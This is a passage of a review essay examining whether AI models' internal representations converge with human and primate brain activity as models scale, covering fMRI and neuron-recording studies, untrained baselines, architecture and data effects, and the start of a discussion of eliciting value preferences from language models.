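López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models. In an early scaling study among them, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used scans of people listening to podcast stories to compare models of different sizes, including the OPT and LLaMA families. The brain score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters (a network's adjustable weights) added about the same amount to the score.

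Even in that study, size explained only part of the result. Scores also rose with the amount of training data and with performance on language tasks, and widening a model's vectors without improving its performance could make its predictions of brain responses worse. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already predicted brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting text did not improve those predictions.

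López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support convergence between models and brains, though not uniformly. But 22 of the 25 studies used regression to predict brain activity from model activity, so a flaw in that method could affect nearly all of them.

### What an untrained network can predict

Larger models have wider vectors, and every extra unit gives the regression another predictor. Testing on held-out inputs guards against fitting noise, but extra width can improve predictions of brain responses even when the network is untrained. A network with random weights responds differently to different sentences, and its activity reflects simple facts such as a sentence's length and its position in a passage. Brain responses also depend on such facts, and a wider random network provides more combinations of them for the regression to use. Engineers use this effect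 in reservoir computing, where they train only a simple output layer on top of a large random network.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, measured how much this matters. They first repeated the usual comparison with 25 trained models from five families. The largest model had 66 billion parameters, and the vectors had between 768 and 9,216 units. They used three sets of reading times and two sets of scans of the language network, the brain areas that specialize in understanding and producing language. One set of scans came from 78 people who listened to stories, and the other, collected by Pereira and colleagues, came from nine people who read several hundred sentences. Scores rose with model size on the Pereira scans and on two of the three sets of reading times, but showed no significant trend with size on the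 story listeners' scans.

They then turned to Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies from before and after training. They scored each trained network and its untrained twin at four depths. On the Pereira scans, the untrained twins also predicted brain responses better the larger they were. To isolate the effect of training, Lin and colleagues subtracted each twin's score from the trained model's. Some invented scores show how this can reverse a trend:

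| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Untrained twin | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Contribution of training | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The larger model has the higher score, but training contributed less to it.

Lin and colleagues made 20 such comparisons, one for each of the five datasets at each of the four depths. In 14 of them, the contribution of training fell significantly as models grew. On both sets of scans, it dropped to about zero at a few billion parameters, but the evidence from the Pereira scans is weaker because the fall was significant at only one depth. A noise ceiling doesn't explain the result. On the Pereira scans, only the 12-billion-parameter model reached the ceiling, at a single depth, and the contribution of training had already disappeared in smaller models well below it.

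In Lin and colleagues' results, the trained models' scores did not generally fall as the models grew, but their lead over untrained versions of the same models did. This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Lin and colleagues suggest, which is that large language models may differ substantially from human sentence processing and that the mismatch gets worse with size. A wide random network also carries information about which words a sentence contains, and therefore something about its meaning, so subtracting its score may remove some real similarity along with the artifact. A difference of zero means that we can't distinguish a trained model from a random network of the same shape using these recordings. That is a good reason to distrust the early scaling trend, but it doesn't show that larger models have lost anything they share with the brain.

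Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 language models with scans of six people who had read 243 of the Pereira sentences. The noise ceiling was a correlation of only 0.32. The best model, a version of OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 65% of that ceiling, or a raw correlation of about 0.21. The scores held up after Parra compressed the scans to 50 dimensions, but this doesn't address the concern of Lin and colleagues about the width of the model's vectors.

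Parra also tested three networks of similar design that had been trained on proteins instead of text, and they showed no similarity to the brain. So the design and training objective are not enough to produce a high similarity score. But a network built for amino acid sequences may barely process an English sentence, so it is a less demanding control than an untrained language model, which can at least take the words as input.

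### Outgrowing the language network

Researchers can also control for width by taking the same number of units from every model. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Language to Cognition* by adapting the procedure neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person's brain. With the number of units fixed, Lin and colleagues report, the fit to brain recordings did not change with model size.

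The study also followed the models through training. A poster on the work, *The LLM Language Network* by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, lists eight model sizes, 34 checkpoints spanning about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), five sets of brain recordings and one set of behavioral data. The models' fit to the brain data improved early in training and then leveled off or declined, although the models kept learning. The fit was more closely related to the models' formal competence, their command of grammar and other patterns of language, than to their functional competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. None of the brain benchmarks was saturated, so the fit did not stop improving because scores had reached their maximum.

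These results are compatible with convergence if the language network mainly processes linguistic form. A model that later learns how people reason or bargain would then need to match other parts of the brain, which scans of the language network could not test. Still, much of what makes large models more useful than small ones came without any measurable gain in similarity.

### Three billion parameters are enough

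A newer set of models shows the same leveling off. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of nine people listening to stories from the Moth Radio Hour. They tested LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They divided the brain score of each model's best layer by a noise ceiling, estimated from how well the listeners' brain activity predicted one another's, and excluded voxels with a ceiling below 0.05.

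Models with 3 billion parameters scored as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models differed by 0.000 on the normalized scale, and both scored 0.07 higher than the 1.5-billion model. The 7-billion model scored slightly lower than both, so the score does not follow size closely even within one family.

Oota and colleagues then compressed the models, either by storing their numbers at lower precision or by deleting their smallest weights. Most methods of reducing precision left the brain score nearly unchanged, and so did deleting 10–25% of the weights. Yet compression impaired the models' handling of syntax, word forms and the connections between sentences. If the brain score tracked formal competence, we would expect it to have fallen too. Perhaps the scans are too coarse to detect the damage, or the score depends mostly on which words occur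 and what they mean, which even a damaged model can represent.

The experiment's design may also have limited the larger models' scores. Each model received at most the 20 preceding words, whereas the listeners had heard the whole story up to that point. A larger model's ability to remember events from ten minutes earlier could not have improved its score. The plateau at 3 billion parameters is therefore well supported for short stretches of language, but it might not hold for understanding a long narrative.

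### The same story in three languages

Even if similarity stops growing with size, it matters what the models and brains share. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French speakers who had each listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language. The words sound and look different in each language, but the story is the same. For each language, the study also used a BERT model, an older type of language model, trained on that language alone.

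They first compared the three models with each other. Using half of about 1,650 sentences, they learned a rotation that mapped one model's sentence vectors onto another's, then tested it on the other half. The average correlation was 0.115 above that for untrained models, and it peaked at 0.154 in the later middle layers. So the models shared some structure, but not much.

Zada and colleagues fitted a regression to predict an English listener's brain activity from the English model, then tested its predictions against the brains of people who had heard the story in Chinese or French. The predictions held in most of the regions where they had worked within one language, and the maps of where they worked correlated at 0.974. They were slightly weaker across languages, mainly in areas that process the sounds of speech. These models therefore probably share something with the brain that isn't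 tied to one language. Some of it may be sentence length and timing rather than meaning, because a long sentence in English also tends to be long in translation and comes at the same point in the story.

The three models share a design and are similar in size, so comparing them can't show whether convergence grows with scale. But training on one community's text can be enough for a model to predict brain activity in people who speak another language.

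Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for shared concepts more directly. Seventeen people had thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird" or "emotion", while they saw each one in sentences, in pictures and among related words. For each voxel, the researchers correlated its responses to the 180 concepts between every two of these formats and averaged the three correlations:

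$$C = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[r(\beta_{S},\beta_{P}) + r(\beta_{S},\beta_{W}) + r(\beta_{W},\beta_{P})\right].$$

Here $\beta_S$, $\beta_P$ and $\beta_W$ are the responses to sentences, pictures and word clouds. A high $C$ means the voxel responds to a concept similarly in all three formats. All 15 models tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters, predicted brain activity better where $C$ was higher, even in regions that respond only weakly to language. This is better evidence of shared concepts than a high score in the language network. But the test does not show how finely the concepts match, and distinguishing "bird" from "emotion" is much easier than distinguishing tact from dishonesty.

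### Better classifiers, worse models of visual cortex

Vision researchers usually relate a model's similarity to the brain to how accurately it classifies ImageNet photographs, not to its size. In the 2010s, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognize objects also predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. More accurate networks predicted these responses better, and many neuroscientists hoped that progress in engineering would keep producing better models of the brain.

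In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extend an analysis from 2023 and argue that improving AI models no longer makes them better models of the brain. Their first evidence comes from the public Brain-Score benchmark, which reduces a model's activity to fewer dimensions, fits a regression to recordings from monkey neurons and reports the score of the best layer. Scores rose until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above 70%, more accurate models tended to score lower.

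They found the same reversal in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. They tested roughly 370 vision models from TIMM, a public library, of which 111 had human-level accuracy and four did better than people. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

The third comparison used people instead of monkeys. Participants in an online game highlighted the parts of a picture that helped them recognize an object, and Linsley and colleagues compared the resulting maps with the parts each network relied on. The network that matched people best accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps, and it was again far from the most accurate. More accurate networks relied more on background textures, watermarks and other cues that people find less important.

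These results concern accuracy and provide little evidence about size. Among the less accurate models, better accuracy and more training data went with a better fit to the monkey neurons. Among the more accurate ones, none of the features Linsley and colleagues examined, including the number of parameters, explained which models fitted better. Adding parameters to an already accurate vision model therefore seems neither to improve nor to worsen its fit to the neurons.

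The reversal is a problem for the argument that hard tasks have only one kind of solution. Even if only a few kinds of system can score above human level on ImageNet, they need not resemble human brains, which don't score that high. A model's values might likewise become less human-like if developers train it on tasks that reward judgments no person could make. But the decline isn't inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the image features that people use, the networks' fit to monkey neurons improved significantly. This supports adding data about how people reach judgments, as well as what they conclude, as an easier alternative to copying the brain.

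### The comparison of 630 networks

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the opposite trend. They compared 594 vision models (1.33 million to about 1 billion parameters) and 36 language models (0.5 billion to 72 billion) with brain scans of four people looking at photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received captions.

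Shen and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) rather than regression. They scored each model at three quarters of its depth and averaged the scores from the best nine of 180 brain regions (the top 5%). Among vision models, this average had a correlation of 0.53 with ImageNet accuracy. Among language models, its correlation with average performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was 0.89. They conclude that training for performance pushes AI systems towards brain-like representations.

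A positive correlation across all models can hide a decline among the best ones. Suppose six models have accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and brain scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 38 and 36. The correlation is 0.88, even though brain scores fall once accuracy exceeds 70%. Shen and colleagues also fitted a logarithmic curve to their data, which can flatten but cannot fall. Neither the correlation nor the curve can establish their claim that similarity continues to increase as performance approaches the top of the benchmarks. A fairer comparison with the results of Linsley and colleagues would use only the most accurate vision models, especially since both groups took models from the TIMM library. Part of the disagreement may still be real, because human fMRI and recordings from monkey neurons measure different things at very different resolutions.

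The width bias that inflates CKA between artificial networks could also affect this study. Shen and colleagues had 24,980 training stimuli per person, which would keep the bias small in the ordinary version of CKA. However, they used a kernel that converts distances into similarities:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The setting $\sigma$ determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Shen and colleagues used fixed values from 20 to 100. In an idealized network with $d$ independent units of variance 1, the squared distance between two inputs is about $2d$, so a typical kernel entry is $e^{-d/\sigma^2}$. At $\sigma = 28$, this is 0.38 for a network with 768 units and 0.005 for one with 4,096. Because the wider network's kernel is nearly zero off the diagonal, it is easier to match by chance. With 24,980 inputs, its chance CKA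 with any given brain region would be about 3.5 times that of the narrower network.

Real activity is less evenly spread, and rescaling it before computing the kernel could remove the effect. Shen and colleagues also found that models kept roughly the same ranking at other values of $\sigma$ and with measures based on nearest neighbors, which this bias does not affect, so the trend is unlikely to be just an artifact of width. But Shen and colleagues report scores without a baseline from shuffled inputs or a noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the similarity exceeds chance or how much of the brain's response is left to explain.

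Fixing the depth in advance avoids the bias towards deeper models. But averaging only the best nine regions raises every score and allows two models to get the same score by matching different parts of the brain.

Shen and colleagues also tracked the models' similarity to the brain during training. In Pythia language models, it stabilized after about 10% of the training text, before performance on two language tasks had improved much. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a stepping stone to ability. The early plateau agrees with what AlKhamissi and colleagues found in the brain's language network, but it may only mean that models learn common words and broad topics first, and that these are most of what the scans can detect. In the middle layers, similarity later declined somewhat while the models continued to improve.

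### High scores without shared computation

A high brain score does not necessarily mean that a model computes as the brain does, because the regression behind the score can ignore most of the model's activity. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between predicting brain activity and resembling the brain.

One study compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. The models differed in architecture, training data and objective, but for most brain regions, several were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual region.

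The reference is low because one person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's, while a model's activity contains no scanner noise. A reference based on the average of the other nine people is substantially higher. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had become as brain-like as a human brain. Representational similarity analysis also showed no sign that they had reached the level of another brain.

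Höfling and colleagues therefore added a cross-region test. In a brain, early visual areas such as V1 respond to simple features like edges, while later areas respond to more complex ones like faces. V1 in one person should therefore resemble V1 in another person most, neighboring areas somewhat less and distant areas least. The pattern for a brain region $r$ is a list of its similarities to every region in another person's brain:

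$$\alpha_r = \big[M(r,1),\, M(r,2),\, \ldots,\, M(r,N)\big],$$

where $M$ is the similarity measure and $N$ the number of regions. A model layer gets a list of the same kind, and the test score is the correlation between the two lists.

An invented example with four visual areas shows why this catches something that a single score misses:

| | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 of another person | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
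| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Model A matches V1 better than model B does, but it matches everything else too. Its pattern correlates at only 0.37 with that of the real V1, compared with 0.99 for model B. Model B behaves more like V1, though model A would be useful for predicting scans.

In the real data, these patterns were highly consistent from person to person. For several regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between areas, which Höfling and colleagues took from scans of 1,065 other people. None of the 47 models matched the brain patterns as closely as people's brains matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models with the highest overall scores, did especially badly on this test for most regions. For most regions, few models did well on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

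Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and models both adapt to the regularities of natural scenes, such as edges and textures, and that this could produce moderate similarity scores even if the two solve visual problems differently. This would also explain why scores initially rise with accuracy. Poor models might become more similar to the brain as they learn these regularities, then improve by methods of their own.

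The failure of the cross-region test means that a high brain score isn't enough to show that a model arrives at its responses in a human way. Models could still have human concepts. A language model could distinguish a promise from a threat as people do without dividing the work between its layers as the brain divides it between areas.

### What the scans leave out

Nearly all these recordings come from people or monkeys who were looking at something, reading or listening. Apart from a few scans of people making moral judgments, the participants did not have to decide what was right or choose between things they wanted, so even the best possible score on these data could not show whether a model weighs a friend's feelings against the truth the way a person does.

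The language network is a particularly poor place to look for values. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) cites findings by Fedorenko and colleagues that nonverbal tasks don't activate it, including those that involve understanding actions or working out what someone else believes. A model could match the language network perfectly and have nothing in common with the systems people use to understand each other's motives.

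Shen and colleagues did find relatively high similarity between language models and the limbic regions, which include the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that helps people compare rewards. But the four participants were passively viewing photographs, so the match could reflect what was in the pictures, such as food or faces, rather than how much anyone valued it.

The models tested also limit these findings. Researchers need access to a network's internal activity to compute a brain score, so they rely on open models. The largest language model in these studies had 72 billion parameters, the largest vision model about 1 billion, and most were much smaller. The leading systems of 2026 are more capable and have had far more training aimed at completing tasks, which could change their representations in ways that size alone does not. In language, the plateau suggests that larger models would fit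 existing scans only slightly better, if at all. In vision, however, the trend reversed near human-level accuracy, and researchers could not have seen this until models became that accurate.

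## How much does architecture matter once data and scale are accounted for?

Most comparisons between networks and brains use finished models, which differ in architecture, training data, objective and size. To find out whether a trained network needs the human architecture, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the others fixed. Several groups have now done this, mostly for vision.

### When scale counts as a substitute

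Scale can substitute for an architectural feature if enough extra training brings a system without that feature to the same similarity with the brain. A system that improves for a while but levels off at a lower score doesn't meet this standard. Researchers often describe how a score $S$ rises with the amount of training $X$ by a curve of the form

$$S(X) = P - A\,X^{-\alpha},$$

where $P$ is the plateau, $A$ is how far below the plateau the system starts (at $X = 1$) and $\alpha$ is how quickly the gap closes.

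Suppose someone trains two networks, one with a feature of the brain's layout and one without it. The plainer network's curve might start lower and rise later but flatten at the same height, which would mean the feature gave only a head start. Or it might rise just as steeply but flatten lower, in which case no amount of training would close the gap. The graphs for these two cases can look identical at first, so comparing the networks at a single size or amount of data can't distinguish them.

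Making up a head start can still take much more training. If the networks share $P$ and $\alpha$ but the plainer one has twice the $A$, it needs $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much training to match the other, which is about 76 times as much at $\alpha = 0.16$.

Two networks can reach the same plateau while both remain far from the brain. Scale would then make up for the architectural difference between them, but not for whatever the brain has that they both lack.

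### Different starts, the same plateau

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision models from scratch to measure these curves. They trained several families of architecture on anything from one picture per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs of everyday things. They then fitted regressions to recordings from four visual areas in monkeys, from V1 to inferior temporal cortex, and checked whether the models confused the same objects as primates do. Both measures have a maximum score of 1.

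Two of the families, residual networks and EfficientNets, consist entirely of convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions and must learn more from data. The convolutional networks resembled the monkey recordings fairly well before any training, whereas the transformers resembled them less at first and needed more pictures to begin improving. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections, did best when pictures were scarce. With enough data, these differences mostly disappeared.

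For convolution and recurrence, then, the results look like a head start. But the fitted curves show how far the common plateau is from the brain. With $C$ as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by $10^{13}$,

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behavior}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}.$$

These formulas give the following scores:

| Operations in training | Similarity to neurons | Similarity in behavior |
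|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Similarity to neurons levels off at less than half of the possible score. The same kind of plateau appeared in models trained without labels and across 94 publicly available models, some of them trained on much larger datasets. Scale can therefore replace convolution in matching these recordings, but it has not replaced the other factors that shape how a monkey's visual system responds.

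An older study, *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021), also found a shortfall shared by all the networks it tested. It compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI using representational similarity analysis, a stricter measure because it doesn't reweight a model's activity. Some networks fully captured the lower-level representations of real objects, but none fully captured the higher-level ones. For artificial objects, no network fully captured either level. The results were similar across architectures and types of training, and adding recurrent connections didn't help.

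The fitted curve for behavior approaches a perfect score, but halving the remaining shortfall takes $2^{1/0.06}$, or roughly 100,000, times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, so the perfect score is only a distant extrapolation. The upward trend is better supported, and it shows that networks can keep becoming more primate-like in which objects they confuse even after their match to neurons has almost stopped improving.

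This could be good news about training for anyone who cares more about what an AI system does than how it does it. But in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) point out that the agreement in behavior is perhaps to be expected, since people assigned the labels in the training data. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same upward trend in networks trained without labels, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the behavioral test still fits a classifier to labeled pictures. Confusing a dog with a bear is also much simpler behavior than deciding whether to keep a promise.

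### The effect of the training data

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) ran controlled comparisons among 224 existing models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. The preprint of this work, *Large-scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, reports that convolutional networks and transformers predicted human fMRI responses almost equally well when other factors were held constant, as did networks with very different training objectives. The images a network was trained on made the largest difference.

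The same group found in 2021, in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, that removing convolution had very little effect on how well 72 models fitted 16 visual regions. The training task did matter in that study, however. The two studies are compatible if the effect of the task depends on which tasks are compared.

Conwell and colleagues also found that many of their models had similar brain scores despite clearly different representations. They conclude that the regression may be too flexible to detect differences that architecture causes, which weakens the evidence that architecture matters little.

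Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, separately varied model size, amount of training and type of picture. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, and compared them with fMRI scans of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four people. MEG tracks the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment.

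Training raised the average brain score from 0.03 to 0.09, and half of the final score was in place after about 2% of the training. Size had a smaller effect. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the final score from 0.096 to 0.107, with most of the gain in higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex. (The 0.09 appears to belong to a version with 7 billion parameters, so the two sets of averages are probably not comparable.)

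Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same size and architecture on 10 million pictures each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs did best in most brain regions, even in V1, an early visual area. Since the networks differed only in their training data, the data alone produced the difference.

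More data of the wrong kind can do almost nothing to make a network resemble the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a network on 1.2 million images of handwritten digits, and its similarity to the brain hardly changed. For suitable pictures, they estimate that the best way to use ten times as much computation is to show the network about five times as many samples and make it only twice as large.

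Variety also determines how well data can make up for missing structure. *Computational origins of shape perception* compared convolutional networks and transformers with the same learning objective and restricted visual input. The transformers needed views from many angles to learn about shape, while the convolutional networks usually needed only a few. Both failed when the views came in shuffled order. A built-in assumption therefore reduced the need for varied views, and repeating the same few views would do little to make up for lacking that assumption.

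### What a network has before it learns

Testing an untrained network seems to measure directly what architecture contributes, because the network has learned nothing. In the vision models of Gokce and Schrimpf, some untrained networks already had responses resembling those of monkey neurons, but none behaved like primates. The convolutional layout alone produced useful responses to visual patterns but no ability to recognize objects.

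Raugel and colleagues found that a network's architecture alone also doesn't put its stages of processing in a brain-like order. In a trained network, early layers best predict the brain's early responses and late layers best predict its later ones, with a correlation of 0.96 between layer depth and response timing. Before training, this correlation was negative because the deepest layers best predicted the fast, simple responses.

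An untrained language model can score high on fit to brain data for reasons unrelated to its architecture. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of model on the same texts: GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed vector; an LSTM, which is a recurrent network; and two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT. They compared the models with fMRI scans of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*.

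Before training, the LSTM had a brain score of about 0.063, which was 0.016 higher than GPT-2's and 0.007 higher than BERT's. Untrained GloVe, which is only a list of random vectors, did as well as the LSTM, so the LSTM's higher score doesn't show that recurrence makes a network more brain-like from the start. Pasquiou and colleagues explain that a word such as "the" occurs in both the training and test parts of the story and evokes similar brain responses each time. The regression can use this repetition when the word always has the same vector. An untrained transformer represents the same word differently in different contexts, so it loses this advantage.

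This weakens Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 suggestion that the good scores of untrained language models are evidence for rich innate structure in the human cortex, since a random list of words has no such structure. *Topoformer* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It describes a language model whose units are arranged spatially, roughly as neurons are in the cortex. Before training, the model's match with the brain's language network varied greatly between participants and was not statistically significant.

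Training changed the ranking that Pasquiou and colleagues had found. It raised the LSTM's score by 0.031 and each transformer's by about 0.045, which put BERT ahead of the LSTM. The voxels that gained most overlapped by 75% across the three networks, but by only 18% with the voxels that untrained networks predicted best. The networks therefore learned similar things despite their different architectures, at least for these small models with no more than four layers.

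BERT also outperformed GPT-2 throughout the language network, although it processes text less like a person does. GPT-2 uses only the words so far, whereas BERT also uses later words, which a listener hasn't heard yet. A model can evidently score higher by dropping a constraint that applies to the brain.

### Recurrence in larger language models

Human listeners can't replay a whole conversation word for word, so they carry forward a compressed impression of it. Recurrent networks work in a similar way, while a transformer can look back at every word in its input. If this feature of the brain mattered much, recurrent models should have an advantage over transformers trained on the same text.

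Early comparisons favored transformers over recurrent models. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a test of 43 models in which transformers predicted brain recordings better. But the models also differed in size and training data.

*Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) controlled for data by comparing Pythia transformers with two modern recurrent designs, RWKV and Mamba, all trained on the same large collection of English text. The recurrent models matched the transformers at predicting measures of how people understand language as they read or hear it. This result doesn't show whether the models' internal representations are alike, but it gives no reason to think that either architecture's kind of memory is essential.

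*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) also points to the data. It used the same architecture and training recipe for five sets of text, English and several kinds of computer code. Similarity to the brain's language network did not rise from models trained on low-level code to those trained on high-level code, which is further from the machine's own instructions. It should have risen if abstract structure were enough, and the study attributes the similarity to learning natural language.

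### When the training signal changes

Architecture, as defined here, includes the signals that train a system, which have received less attention than convolution or recurrence. Nearly all the networks above learn by computing one measure of error at the output and passing corrections back through every layer. Many neuroscientists consider this method biologically implausible.

Parthasarathy and colleagues changed the training signals but kept the architecture of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained its first two stages separately, each to respond similarly to two distorted versions of the same image patch while limiting duplicate information across its units. The second stage used patches twice as large and distortions twice as strong, to suit its greater capacity.

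The resulting model predicted the responses of neurons in V2, the second area of visual cortex, better than versions of AlexNet trained in the usual way. When the researchers added more layers and trained them to recognize objects, the full network also handled unfamiliar kinds of images better and matched human behavior more closely.

Better performance had not produced this improvement. Among models on the Brain-Score benchmark, recognition accuracy correlated with similarity to human behavior (0.57) but did not correlate positively with the fit to V1 or V2. This is the best evidence so far that a training signal can have effects that scale hasn't replaced. It also concerns the part of the brain's architecture that Byrnes emphasizes, although learning to ignore small distortions in a picture is very different from learning to care what other people think.

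### What different networks share

If networks with different designs are about equally brain-like, the reason may be that they all learned the same few features. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the ones that most resembled human fMRI responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain.

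This supports the view that convergence doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It also shows that these comparisons depend on only a small part of a network's activity.

Some of what artificial networks share may come from how they learn. *Representation Biases* reports that trained networks tend to represent some features much more strongly than others, partly according to how simple the features are. This tendency appears in convolutional networks, transformers and plainer designs, and it usually persists when engineers change the details of training. Such a bias would make very different architectures look alike, and comparing them with one another couldn't reveal it.

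Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a formula that separates what networks share from what architecture and training add:

$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x) \odot m(x)\big) + \eta.$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes an input has, and it is the same for every network. The list $m(x)$ gives the strength of each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The matrix $A$ assigns each attribute a direction in the network's activity, and $\eta$ is noise. Both $m$ and $A$ depend on architecture and training.

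Two networks can represent the same attributes but differ in which animals they represent as most similar. A bat, for example, flies like a robin and is a mammal like a dog. If the directions for the two attributes are at right angles and there is no noise, the similarity between two animals is the sum of the squared strengths of the attributes they share. A network that gives flying a strength of 2 and being a mammal a strength of 1 scores the bat's similarity to the robin at 4 and to the dog at 1. A network with the strengths reversed scores them at 1 and 4, which makes the bat more similar to the dog.

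When Bangachev and colleagues subtracted each network's average activity and rescaled the vectors, the networks consistently became more similar. Part of architecture's effect is therefore easy to undo. But the correction is the same for every input, so it can't in general reverse differences in which attributes matter most.

### The features that no comparison removes

The third premise of the convergence argument is that a network does not need the human architecture. The experiments support a narrower claim, that it does not need convolution or recurrence to reach the level of brain similarity that other artificial networks reach. A simple model shows why this says little about the brain's reward and emotional systems. Let each architectural feature add a fixed amount to the plateau:

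$$P = c + \beta_1\,(\text{convolution}) + \beta_2\,(\text{recurrence}) + \beta_3\,(\text{innate drives}),$$

where each feature is 1 if the system has it and 0 if it doesn't. Studies that vary the first two features can show that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are close to zero. But innate drives are 0 in every network tested, so the results fit any value of $\beta_3$ equally well. Adding another thousand networks without drives would not help.

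The brain has drives and these networks don't, but they differ in so many other ways that the plateau at 0.48 can't be attributed to any one difference. The networks could fall short because they lack drives, learn by gradient descent, or have no experience of moving through physical space. The shortfall could also come from the limits of a linear fit to a few hundred recording sites. Even if drives matter little for recognizing objects, they might matter a great deal for judging people.

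Studies that include a reward signal are rare, and the reward usually has a modest role. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* combined fixed representations from vision networks with simple reward-driven learning rules, and compared the results with how people learn new objects. The reward here helps a learner tell objects apart, and nothing in it corresponds to wanting company or feeling ashamed.

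A fairer test would be to train pairs of networks with the same layout, size and data, give only one of each pair something like Byrnes's Approval Reward, and compare both with people making choices that matter to them. If, with enough scale, the network without the reward became as similar to people as the one with it, scale would have replaced that part of the brain's architecture.

The training data would still make the result harder to interpret, because both networks would learn from pictures or text that already reflect human interests. Even the ordinary photographs in Raugel and colleagues' experiment came largely from public Instagram posts and street views. If training made up for the missing drives, it would do so through human data and not through scale alone.

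## Does the convergence reach moral and value concepts?

Scale can make a human-like brain unnecessary only if convergence includes value concepts such as harm, fairness and honesty. Experiments with photographs, captions and podcast stories can't test this directly, but several groups have now compared what language models prefer and how they represent moral concepts.

Some of these studies compare models with one another, and others compare models with people. The two comparisons provide different evidence. Models could easily resemble one another without resembling people, because they learn from overlapping text and their developers then train them for similar jobs.

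### Fitting a scale of values to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model picks outcome $x$ over outcome $y$. A preference here is just how often a model outputs one answer instead of the other.

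To turn these probabilities into a scale, they assumed that each outcome $o$ has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

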